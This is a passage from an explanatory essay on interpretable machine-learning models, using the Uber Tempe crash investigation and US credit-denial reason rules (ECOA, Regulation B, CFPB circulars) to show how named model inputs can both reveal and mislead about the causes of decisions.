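The readable log also didn't prevent the crash. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company changed the rule only after someone died. Researchers found the Pong agent's fault while it was still winning, whereas the Tempe investigators, as far as the NTSB's account shows, read the classes to explain a failure after it happened.

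### What an unnamed driving system would have recorded

Suppose the car had instead used one large network that turns sensor data into steering and braking through a dense embedding. Investigators would still have had the video, laser measurements, speed and moment of braking. They could have shown that the woman was within range of the sensors and that the car didn't respond. They could also have replayed the scene with changes, such as removing the bicycle or painting a crosswalk on the road, to see when the network braked. This might have led them to the missing crosswalk as a cause, but it would have taken many replays and a realistic way to alter the sensor data.

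But such a network might not have had this fault, because the named classes that made it easier to find also helped cause it. The rule that discarded earlier positions existed only because the software sorted objects into named classes and treated a new class as a new object. A network that kept a learned summary of each object's movement would have had no label whose change could erase that summary. It could still have failed in another way, such as by learning from its training data that people cross only at crosswalks.

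The assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks is a good example of the "brittle human priors" that Waymo warns against. But Waymo's driving model still produces named objects along with its learned embeddings.

With that design, a car could keep a learned record of how an object has moved even when the object's class changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle". After a crash, however, investigators would have to establish more than they did in Tempe. If the log listed "pedestrian, crossing" and the car hadn't braked, the part that chose the action might have ignored that label and relied on the embedding. Investigators could test this by replaying the scene with a different label and checking whether the car's action changed. The named output is still useful as an alarm, because a separate program can compare "pedestrian, crossing" with the planned route and brake if the two conflict.

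### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this requirement to AI in two pieces of guidance. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders may not use a complex model if it leaves them unable to give accurate reasons for their decisions. A note adds that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret. This is close to Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

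Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told them not to tick the closest item if it isn't the real reason. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't an acceptable explanation, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. "Purchasing history" is probably too vague if the model reacted to a particular type of shop.

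The two circulars were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew on May 12, 2025, and the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the notice doesn't dispute what the documents said.

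The requirement behind them was still in place in August 2026, when the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B required reasons to accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The bureau had by then amended the regulation in other ways, but the duty to give reasons isn't among the core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

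A lender whose model adds up named inputs can meet this requirement by reading off how much each input contributed to the score. If the model instead condenses an applicant's bank transactions into a dense embedding, the lender could report that the embedding's 307th number was too low, but that would be useless to the applicant. It could also use a second model to guess at a reason, or change the transactions and run the original model again. If removing payments to one pawnshop changes the decision, the lender has something specific to report, but it has to think of testing those payments or try a great many changes.

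### A correct reason that misses the cause

The principal reason for a decision can be unclear even when the model is fully readable. Suppose a lender adds up points for three inputs and approves anyone who reaches 100. An applicant gets 85.

| Input | Her points | Below the maximum by | Below the average applicant by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Payment record | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 20 | 6 |

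The main reason for her refusal is her time at the address if the lender compares her points with the maximum, but her income if it compares them with the average applicant's. The points are exact either way, but only the first reason would help her much. With the maximum for years at her address she would have 105 points, while with the maximum for income she would have 95 and still be refused. The lender can list all three inputs here, but if there were hundreds, the choice of comparison would determine which reasons she sees, because the CFPB considers, in its interpretation, more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

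Suppose the notice gives "length of residence" as the reason for refusal. The regulation allows this wording, and the CFPB uses it as an example of a reason that doesn't explain how or why the factor counted. The reason is also accurate, because a longer stay would have changed the decision. But suppose many people with new addresses in the lender's old records had moved because they lost their jobs, and the job loss was why they failed to repay. This applicant moved for a better job. Her short residence caused the refusal, but it doesn't make her less likely to repay.

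The asthma term had the same problem. Asthma lowered the model's score, but asthma patients had a lower death rate because they received intensive care. In both cases the name correctly identifies what the model used, but someone who reads it as a real-world cause will draw the wrong conclusion. To find the mistake, the lender would have to ask why borrowers with new addresses more often failed to repay, and check whether that still holds among people who moved for work.

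An accurately named input can also stand in for something the lender is not allowed to consider. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice listing "rental history" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal this. Detecting it requires comparing outcomes across groups of applicants. Lenders now have less legal reason to do so, because the amended regulation no longer treats unintended effects on a protected group as discrimination. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that the change, in effect since July 2026, leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws intact, so it mainly affects credit cards, personal loans and other credit not secured by a home.

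A pattern like this might be visible across thousands of applicants' notices, but not in just one. A 2023 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule would have required lenders to tell the government why they refused credit to small businesses. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, the bureau dropped those reasons from the required data in May 2026.

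The notices are better suited to finding errors in a single person's data. If an applicant has lived at her address for eleven years and the lender's file shows one, a notice that lists "length of residence" shows her where to look. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 goes further by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The applicant who moved for a better job would have nothing to correct, because every value in her file is right.
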